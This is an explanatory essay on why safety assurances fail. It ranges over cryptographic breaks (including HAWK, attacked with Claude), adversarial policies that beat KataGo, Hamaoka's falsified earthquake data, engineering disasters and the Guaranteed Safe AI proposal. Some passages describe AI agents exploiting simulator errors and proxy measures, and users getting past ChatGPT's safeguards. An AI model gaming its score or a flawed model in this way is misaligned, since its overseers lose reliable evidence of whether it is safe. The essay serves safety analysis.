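The Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 had the first problem. When a device joins a network, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on a fresh secret key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret, and no attack on it had been known for about 14 years. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset counters whose values must never repeat under the same key, which made the encryption much weaker.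 The proof was correct, and the attacker never learned the key. But the proof's model did not cover when a device should install the key, so reinstalling it violated none of the proven properties. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, had the second problem. A digital signature shows that a message comes from its sender. HAWK's security depended on how hard it is to tell whether two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same shape seen in different ways. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme faster.

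Experts reviewed HAWK for two years in a NIST competition without finding such a symmetry. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. One of the AI agents had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

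For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. That would remove much of its advantage over competing schemes, and the designers withdrew it.

The AI had earlier work to build on. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, explains that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. HAWK had survived two years of review because a limited number of experts had stopped just short of this attack, so the review looks less reassuring and the AI's achievement less remarkable.

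In October 2026 a much more widely used assumption failed. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that needs at most about

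2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn, however small c is. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Both companies published computer-checked proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler refutation a month later.

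Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". According to one of them, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another should take exponential time if ETH holds. That theorem is still valid even though ETH is false, but it no longer gives any reason to believe the problem is hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the conclusions of such theorems may still be true. For instance, the new algorithm gives no improvement on the travelling salesman problem.

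The practical effect is also tiny so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A false assumption does no harm if it holds everywhere people use it, but HAWK's assumption failed at key sizes its designers had proposed.

People had believed ETH for much the same reason they trusted HAWK. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on ETH and two similar assumptions. He believed them because many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and he also cited his own opinion. All three assumptions were refuted within about a month. One of the other two was that no algorithm can take substantially fewer than n² steps to find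 three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992.

Gasarch proposes assuming only that nobody can do it in substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster algorithm. This weaker assumption works like an engineering margin, because a slightly faster algorithm would not break it. Failed searches for a flaw are still some evidence that an assumption holds. A fourth assumption on his list, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

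### A weak player that beats a champion

Go programs are a cleaner test of what a searcher can do, because researchers can measure average and worst-case performance in the same system. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its internal settings, and it made only legal moves.

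Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured the whole group. Human experts learned to use the same tactic without a computer's help.

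KataGo looks ahead before each move, but searching more positions only partly corrected the mistake. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
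|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence stopped the original attacker completely, but a modified version of the attacker still won, using a slightly different ring. A new attacker used an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attacker beat one defended version in 91% of games, though less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

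The nine-round defence made attacks harder. A new attacker with under 5% of the defended program's training budget won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Even so, the program had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, which a human beginner can pick up from a short explanation.

Learning to resist any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become fully robust if its developers could generate enough different attacks to train on.

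A later defence shows why the choice of test matters. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two types of neural network to help a program account for the whole board, which cut the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they tested it on 24 games from the original attacker, not against a new one trained to beat the improved program. That original attacker had also failed completely against KataGo's first defence.

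### Agents that exploit a simulator

A program can exploit a model's errors even when there is no opponent. Suppose an AI agent chooses its actions by trying them in a learned simulator, and the simulator wrongly gives a very high score to one plan in a million. The simulator is almost perfect on randomly chosen plans, but an agent that searches well enough for the highest score will choose a plan that the simulator got wrong. Similarly, a fund that picks the trades that look safest picks those whose risk it has underestimated.

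In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In early experiments, an agent learned to exploit a flaw in the model by moving in ways that stopped the simulated fireballs from forming, but this did not work in the real game.

The score was the number of time steps an agent survived, up to 2,100. When the simulator had almost no randomness, its monsters hardly fired. Agents trained there averaged 2,086 in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, no better than moving at random. With more randomness, they averaged 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. Randomness made the simulator harder to exploit, but too much made the game so hard that agents learned less.

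A developer who relied only on the simulated score would have chosen the worst agents. The error showed up only in the real game, and a real-world trial of an agent that controls something dangerous may not be harmless.

### Hamaoka's chosen earthquake

At Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant, the analysts themselves searched for the gap in the model. The plant stands on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors down after the Fukushima accident and later applied to restart Units 3 and 4. To restart them, it had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it had chosen a severe enough design earthquake.

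In 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it simulated 20 ground motions under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Its design earthquake had a peak acceleration of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. In 2023 the NRA regarded this design earthquake as "generally appropriate", according to NEI Magazine.

Chubu had not followed its own method. Before 2018, it made several sets of 20 waves and submitted only one set. Later, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees first picked the wave they wanted, then chose 19 others that made it look like the average.

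An invented example shows how much further the second method can lower the result. Suppose the simulated peaks have a standard deviation of 20% of their true average. The average of 20 waves would vary by about 4.5% from one set to the next, so choosing the lowest of ten sets would typically lower the result by about 7%. But about one wave in six is at least 20% below the average. With a few hundred simulations, an analyst could start with a wave 20% too low and easily find 19 more with peaks around that level.

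The NRA could not detect the deception from the 20 waves it received, because Chubu had selected them to pass that check. Deceiving the NRA would have been much harder if it had chosen the conditions for the 20 simulations itself or asked for every wave Chubu had calculated.

The NRA received an outside tip in February 2025. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The other 17 lacked the records needed to judge them, according to 张. The committee concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Some staff had felt pressured by delays to the restart.

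Chubu has withdrawn its applications, and its president and chairman have resigned. It intends to reapply after reforms, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of its four categories. 张 adds that the authorities expect to penalise the company before the end of the year.

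### Searching before the attacker does

Defenders can search too, before anyone depends on the system. Nobody had deployed HAWK when its weakness was found. NIST publishes its candidates so that outsiders will attack them, and an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a flaw. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a search would find such a flaw 90% of the time but finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. A better searcher can therefore undermine old reassurances even though the system hasn't changed, as happened with HAWK.

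Checking what a search finds also takes work. In the same project as the HAWK attack, Claude spent about a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used worldwide. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects such checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography.

A worst-case proof covers every situation in the model, whether chance or an attacker selects it, so engineers don't need to guess how well an attacker can search those situations. An average-case guarantee limits the chance of harm when situations arise with stated frequencies, so an attacker can defeat it by changing the frequencies. A worst-case proof helps even when the model is incomplete. The attack on WPA2 succeeded only through a step that the protocol's proof did not cover, and the key that the proof protected stayed secret.

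## What the cases share and where they differ

As far as anyone has reported, nobody saw a sign of the flaw in WPA2 until two researchers found it. In most of the other cases, though, somebody had evidence of trouble before the assurance failed.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Stated limit or probability | What happened | Warning beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Wind pushes steadily on the deck | Winds of 120 mph | Fell at about 42 mph | Yes: the deck heaved from the start |
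| Challenger, 1986 | The joints would seal in the cold | Flown down to 53°F; managers put the loss rate at 1 in 100,000 | A joint failed at about 31°F; 7 died | Yes: engineers advised against launching |
| United 232, 1989 | Engine fragments would miss at least one hydraulic system | Harm to other systems "extremely remote" | Lost all three systems; 112 died | Yes: a similar disk burst in 1970 |
| Roselawn, 1994 | Margin would cover larger droplets | Droplets up to 50 microns | Droplets of 40 to 400 microns; 68 died | Yes: five earlier incidents |
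| Ariane 5, 1996 | A velocity value would fit in 16 bits | 32,767 | Both units shut down; rocket lost | None known |
| LTCM, 1998 | Correlations would stay low and other traders would buy | Volatility of 14.5% a year | Lost 92% in nine months | Partly: others were selling by July |
| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Walkers' sideways pushes would cancel | No figure in the codes | Swayed by up to 7 cm | Yes: researchers described the effect in 1993 |
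| Columbia, 2003 | A formula that overestimated damage from small debris would do so for large debris | Debris up to 3 cubic inches | Foam of 1,200 cubic inches; 7 died | Yes: the formula predicted penetration |
| Bank VaR, 2007–08 | Markets would resemble recent years | Two or three exceedances a year | 50 at UBS in 2008 | Partly: LTCM's models had failed similarly |
| Mortgage CDOs, 2007–08 | Mortgage pools would mostly fail separately | AAA: 0.36% chance of default in ten years | 27 of 30 Merrill Lynch tranches fell to junk | Partly: specialists had published the formula's faults |
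| Air France 447, 2009 | The icing standard covered cruising flight | Cloud up to 30,000 feet | Ice blocked all three probes at 35,000 feet; 228 died | Yes: other crews had lost speed readings |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Each region's largest earthquake had already happened | Tsunami of 6.1 metres | 13.1 metres; three meltdowns | Yes: TEPCO had calculated up to 15.7 metres |
| WPA2, 2017 | It did not matter when a device installed a key | Proof that the key stays secret | Attackers could force a device to reuse a key | None known |
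| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pilots would react within seconds | One false activation per 100,000 hours | Two crashes; 346 died | Yes: a test pilot took over 10 seconds |
| Key Bridge, 2024 | The fenders would stop the port's ships | Had stopped a 390-foot ship | A 984-foot ship brought it down; 6 died | Partly: a method for calculating the risk existed |
| HAWK, 2026 | Nobody could find a certain symmetry | 2^64 steps to recover a key | 2^38 steps | Partly: earlier attacks had come close |
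| Hamaoka, 2026 | The operator had submitted a typical earthquake wave | 1,200 gal | Staff had picked the wave first | Yes: whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021 |

Some of these limits were formal, such as the icing rules, while others were only what people relied on, such as the Key Bridge's record of stopping a smaller ship.

### Failures that overlapped

Nine of the seventeen assurances failed in more than one of the five ways that an assurance's condition can be false:

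| Why the condition was false | Cases |
|---|---|
| Input beyond the range | Fukushima, Challenger, Columbia, Roselawn, Air France 447, Ariane 5, Key Bridge, bank VaR |
| Omitted mechanism | Tacoma Narrows, Millennium Bridge, 737 MAX, LTCM, WPA2 |
| Common cause | United 232, Ariane 5, Air France 447, Fukushima, Challenger, LTCM, mortgage CDOs |
| Later change | Key Bridge, Ariane 5, 737 MAX, LTCM |
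| Deliberate search | HAWK, WPA2, Hamaoka, mortgage CDOs |

In four cases (Fukushima, Challenger, Air France 447 and Ariane 5), an input went beyond the range the system was designed or tested for, and the backups failed together. These problems are connected because a tsunami, a cold night or a cloud of ice crystals reaches every copy of a component at once. Backups are therefore least dependable in untested conditions. Failure rates from ordinary service are a poor guide to this risk, because ordinary faults mostly affect one copy at a time.

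### Neglect, the limits of testing, or complexity

In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner found that unheeded warnings had preceded a series of disasters, which he called failures of foresight. Vaughan's account of Challenger belongs to the same tradition, as do two reports summarised in PreventionWeb's *Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided*. One blamed the accident on a myth of "absolute safety", and the other on regulators who were not independent of the industry. Turner's view fits the table best, because ten of the seventeen cases had a clear warning.

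In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain errors that nobody could detect. No test reproduces the whole world, so engineers have to decide which parts matter, and they decide using the same theories they are trying to check. Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold.

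The main example in Downer (2010), *Anatomy of a Disaster*, is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had divided the skin into 10-inch panels with straps to stop a tear from spreading, and the design could tolerate a 40-inch crack. Engineers believed no crack could grow that long between inspections, but tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined and ran past the straps. Nobody had tested the combined effect of manufacturing flaws, rivets and salty air.

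WPA2 fits Downer's description well. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) also proposes Fukushima and Challenger as candidates, but they fit less well. Downer writes that no engineering analysis could have identified the danger when TEPCO built the Fukushima plant. But by the IAEA's account, it was already common practice in the 1960s to assume an earthquake larger than any on record. Downer concedes that his case is weaker for 2011, because seismology had advanced by then. He also argues that Challenger's engineers could not have known which oddities in the joint were dangerous. That is plausible for the early erosion, but the night before the launch they identified the cold as a danger and asked to delay it.

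Charles Perrow, another sociologist, gave a different reason why some accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that a system with millions of interacting parts has so many combinations of small faults that some billion-to-one combination will eventually happen. Such accidents are most likely where parts interact in unexpected ways (complexity) and a fault spreads too fast for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A blocked filter cut off cooling water, valves on the backup supply were closed, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve stuck while its indicator gave a false reading.

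Hardly any case in the table looks like one of Perrow's normal accidents. One fan disk destroyed United 232's hydraulics, and Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident. In *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*, he links his theory to the cascade of failures at the plant, but a single wave caused most of them. Air France 447 comes closer, because the blocked probes, the disconnected autopilot and the intermittent stall warning combined to confuse the crew. The table is not a fair test of how common normal accidents are, because it includes only cases where an assumption failed. A fair test may be impossible. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* concludes that the perspective is not falsifiable, partly because no accident-free record can rule out a future normal accident.

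Downer and Perrow do disagree about how much engineers can learn from accidents, and this can be checked. A normal accident teaches them little, because they already knew that parts such as valves can stick. An epistemic accident should teach them a lot, and the same accident should stop happening once they understand it. Flutter supports Downer on this point, because engineers learned to calculate it and Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse after 1940.

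The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that people often confuse. A black swan comes from missing knowledge, while a perfect storm is a rare combination of events that people already understand. She objects that governments and companies use both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. The cases in the table support her objection. Most involved a familiar quantity, such as temperature, droplet size or the length of a ship, at a value nobody had checked. Flutter and the WPA2 flaw were close to black swans, and the waves that arrived in step at Fukushima partly resembled a perfect storm.

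Much of the dispute therefore depends on what people needed to foresee. Few could have predicted the particular accident, but many more could have known that their evidence did not cover the conditions they faced.

### Warnings that came to nothing

A list of disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out the false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems will fail, and 9 of those 10 give a warning. If 30% of the sound systems also give one, that adds 297 false alarms, so only 9 of the 306 warnings, about 3%, come before a failure. Anyone who studied only the ten failures would find a warning in nine of them and think the people involved had been very careless.

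The warning about Citicorp Center may have been a false alarm, but acting on such a warning can still make sense. A 3% chance of disaster easily justifies stronger joints or a generator on higher ground, though it may not justify demolishing a building or closing a reactor for years.

Looking only at famous cases also leaves out the times when reality exceeded the design basis and nothing terrible happened. There are unusually good measurements from two nuclear plants where this occurred.

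### Earthquakes that margin absorbed

On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck 16 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant in north-western Japan. On 23 August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 18 kilometres from North Anna, a two-reactor plant in Virginia. Instruments at the base of the reactor buildings recorded the peak accelerations, which Johnson, in *Niigata-Chuetsu-Oki Earthquake of 16 July 2007 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa NPP*, and Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson (2015), in *Mineral, Virginia USA MW 5.8 Earthquake of 2011*, compare with the design values:

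| Location and direction | Design (gal) | Measured (gal) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 1, east–west | 274 | 680 | 2.5 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 2, east–west | 167 | 606 | 3.6 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6, east–west | 263 | 322 | 1.2 |
| North Anna, north–south | 118 | 259 | 2.2 |
| North Anna, east–west | 118 | 107 | 0.9 |
| North Anna, vertical | 78 | 116 | 1.5 |

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically, and their cooling kept working. A transformer caught fire and a very small amount of radioactive material escaped. IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007) credits conservative assumptions at several stages of the design with making up for an underestimate of the earthquake. Japanese plants also had to withstand fixed multiples of the loads in the ordinary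 building code, and that rule often determined how strong they were. On the floors with instruments, the measured accelerations were close to the design values, so the equipment there faced far less than 3.6 times its design load.

The plant was less well protected against water. A broken fire-fighting pipe flooded part of Unit 1's reactor building, and the IAEA warned that flooding from such failures could have disabled safety equipment. Less than four years later, flooding from a tsunami disabled safety equipment at another TEPCO plant.

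North Anna's peak reading also makes the earthquake look more dangerous than it was. The strongest shaking lasted only one to three seconds. At the frequencies that damage equipment most, the north–south motion exceeded the design by about 12% on average, and the calculated sideways force on the containment building was 7% below its design value. A review in the 1990s had already found that most of the plant's important parts could withstand about 294 gal. Bhargava and colleagues worked for the plant's owner, but inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also found no damage to safety equipment, according to the NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012).

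The IAEA mentions two other Japanese plants where earthquakes had exceeded the design basis in the previous two years without damaging safety equipment. Including Fukushima Daiichi, five plants withstood shaking beyond their design basis. This is encouraging, but five is a small sample. Even if 45% of such earthquakes caused serious damage, there would be about a 5% chance that five in a row would cause none.

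### One accident in 1,900 reactor-years

Another way to avoid relying on famous cases is to count every accident and divide by the total years of operation. Raju did this for commercial reactors in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). By the end of 2012 they had run for 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and fuel had melted in eight reactors. Raju compared that rate with manufacturers' risk assessments for three newer designs. The American average below comes from an NRC staff report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

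| | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Observed worldwide | 1 in 1,900 |
| Observed, counting Fukushima's three reactors once | 1 in 2,500 |
| Calculated, average for American plants | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated, French EPR | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Calculated, American AP1000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Calculated, Russian VVER at Kudankulam, India | 1 in 10 million |

If the last figure had applied to every reactor, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been 0.0015. Raju concluded that the record almost certainly rules out the industry's figures, even if safety had improved exponentially.

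Siu and colleagues object that this treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and rules differ and plants have changed a great deal since Three Mile Island. There is some evidence of improvement. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that accidents costing more than $20 million have become rarer per reactor since the 1970s. The count also depends on how an accident is defined. Two of the eight happened at Saint-Laurent in France, where one melted 50 kilograms of fuel and the other a single fuel channel. Risk assessments usually use "core damage" to mean something more widespread.

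The objection is strongest for the new designs. None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, so the record can't show whether the figures for those designs are right or wrong. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million reactor-years without an accident. The world's reactors add about 450 reactor-years a year, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, so that would take more than 6,000 years.

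The American average is easier to test. The United States had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one was about 17%, so the American record is compatible with the calculation. The worldwide record is not, because if every reactor had matched that average, the chance of six or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 1 in 7,000, even with Fukushima counted once. Either many reactors were much more dangerous than today's American ones, which is likely, or the calculations leave something out.

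Nuclear risk analysts have left out whole scenarios before. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts use for individual components generally agree with experience, and that the larger changes came from adding scenarios. Analysts developed detailed fire models after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and they began to include accidents during shutdown after a French study found that these could be as frequent as accidents at full power. The uncertainty ranges that analysts publish usually cover only the model's inputs, not scenarios that nobody has thought of.

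Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, take the high accident rate as support for Perrow's explanation. But missed warnings or mistaken theories would also raise the rate, so it can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Which remedies worked

A larger design basis helps when engineers know the hazard but have underestimated it, as with the new wall at Tokai Daini, finished two days before the tsunami. But a revised forecast can also be too low. TEPCO raised its design height twice, and the wave still exceeded it by 7 metres.

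Adding margin does not require a better forecast, but the margin has to be against the right kind of failure. Margin saved the plants in the earthquakes above, and it saved Onagawa from the tsunami by less than a metre. The Tacoma Narrows bridge had a large margin against steady wind, but that did not stop it from twisting.

Other protections work even if the model is wrong, because they do not depend on its results. One generator on higher ground saved two reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and engine thrust gave United 232's pilots some control without hydraulics. The building-code rule that strengthened Kashiwazaki-Kariwa likewise did not depend on an estimate of the local earthquake. Such protections still have to work in practice. When Air France 447's automation disconnected, the fallback was a crew who had not trained for that situation.

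Monitoring means checking whether conditions are still those that the assurance assumed. In at least five cases, somebody could have checked this before the harm occurred. They could have compared the forecast for Challenger's launch with the coldest previous launch, the foam that struck Columbia with the debris used in tests, the ships using Baltimore's port with the Key Bridge's fenders, Ariane 5's planned speed with its software's limit, or an airliner's cruising altitude with the icing standard for its probes. Such comparisons take little effort, but they only help if somebody acts on them, and Challenger's managers did not.

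Margin has the most direct evidence, though only for earthquakes, because instruments recorded both the excess load and the plants' survival. Monitoring has far more data. The aviation industry investigates incidents and changes its aircraft in response, and the risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39 between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, although better engines, navigation and training must account for part of that. The evidence for protection that doesn't depend on the model comes from individual rescues, with no failure rates to compare, but it is the only one of the four remedies that can help when an unknown mechanism causes a failure without warning. A larger design basis, used alone, has the weakest record, because it protects only against hazards whose assumed severity the designers thought to increase.

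## What the cases imply for AI safety guarantees

Some AI researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, is the main statement of this approach. It argues that tests can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure that users or attackers later find. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The alternative the paper proposes is close to a design basis written as mathematics, so it raises the same question of what happens when real conditions fall outside that basis.

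### World model, specification and verifier

Besides a world model, the proposal needs a safety specification, which describes the effects people will accept. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI agent controls the pumps that fill a town's water tank, which is 10 metres deep. In the world model, the pumps raise the water by at most 10 centimetres a minute, and a shut-off valve takes at most two minutes to close. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A simple program reads the water level once a minute and closes the valve if the level is above 9.7 metres. At worst, the water is at exactly 9.7 metres at one reading, rises 10 centimetres before the next, and rises another 20 centimetres while the valve closes, which brings it just to the rim. In this model,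 the tank can't overflow, whatever the agent does with the pumps.

More generally, let W be the set of worlds that the model allows and p the highest acceptable probability of harm. The verifier has to show that:

for every w in W, P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ p

For the tank, p is zero. Such a proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested. But it does not show that the real world belongs to W, or that the specification includes everything people care about. For example, a specification that only rules out overflow would still allow the tank to run dry.

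Specifications are harder to write for more open-ended tasks. A chatbot should not give harmful advice, for example, but whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could choose a simpler measure that usually tracks harm, but a capable system that optimises for that measure may find ways to score well while still doing harm.

World models also vary in how trustworthy they are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades them from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the system is safe in every possible world and so needs no model. At level 1, the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, it is proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

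### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that a world model may be wrong, and a footnote in their paper shows how to allow for it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe in the model will meet its specification in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. The formula is pessimistic, because it counts every error in the model as a failure. Even so, a small error rate can greatly weaken a guarantee if an agent acts thousands of times a day. The proof can't supply the value of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world, as does the chance of a flawed analysis in the total-risk identity.

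The authors suggest several ways to handle such errors. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Where people's behaviour is unpredictable, the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each. A system should also check its assumptions while it runs. A self-driving car, for instance, would switch to a backup system with simpler rules when conditions no longer matched its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* goes further, proposing that agents measure the error in their models and correct it as they learn.

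Monitoring is useful only if there is enough margin to respond. Suppose workers install a larger pump, which raises the water in the tank by 15 centimetres a minute. A monitor that compares the actual rise with the 10-centimetre limit detects the change within a minute. If the level was 8 metres when the pump started, the valve closes with the water below 8.5 metres. If the level was already 9.7 metres, the tank overflows, because the water would reach 10.15 metres before the valve closed.

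### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. In his example, engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to check the landing software for bugs, but the check did not cover the physical landing or hardware faults such as a defective transistor. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

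He also thinks the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 the most advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard, since it took Google scientists years to map a millionth of one human brain. Even if a proof about a machine were valid, a buyer would struggle to confirm that it described the machine they had.

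In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone who offers a proof about a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". He would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or would not cause harm.

Recent work has added to these doubts. Yu's literature review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to plan with. Errors in what a system observes or remembers can spread into its decisions and persist when it updates. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This second result is less damaging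 than it sounds, because developers can limit themselves to systems that a verifier certifies, though they will have to reject some safe ones.

### Limits instead of predictions

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers many of these objections. Ammann, one of the 2024 paper's authors, points out that a guarantee does not need exact predictions. For example, the water tank model can't predict the level at noon tomorrow, but it gives an upper limit on how fast the water rises. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and probably some things that can't.

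For viruses, she suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which is far easier than simulating a body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, but that loss is acceptable under a conservative rule. It would still miss other dangers, such as harmful DNA inserted into cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson mentions. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, prefers a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. A proof could then be quite simple, because a biosafety board would already have made the difficult biological judgements.

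One passage in the paper proposes machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A reader accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than this, which is true as far as that passage goes. But another passage proposes an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's biological objections apply much better to that proposal.

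Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but she considers it suitable for power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of AI in general when they argue that the work matters. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

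He also called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which many people will take to mean that nothing can go wrong. But it doesn't count against a model-relative guarantee, which is conditional, because monitoring checks whether the condition still holds.

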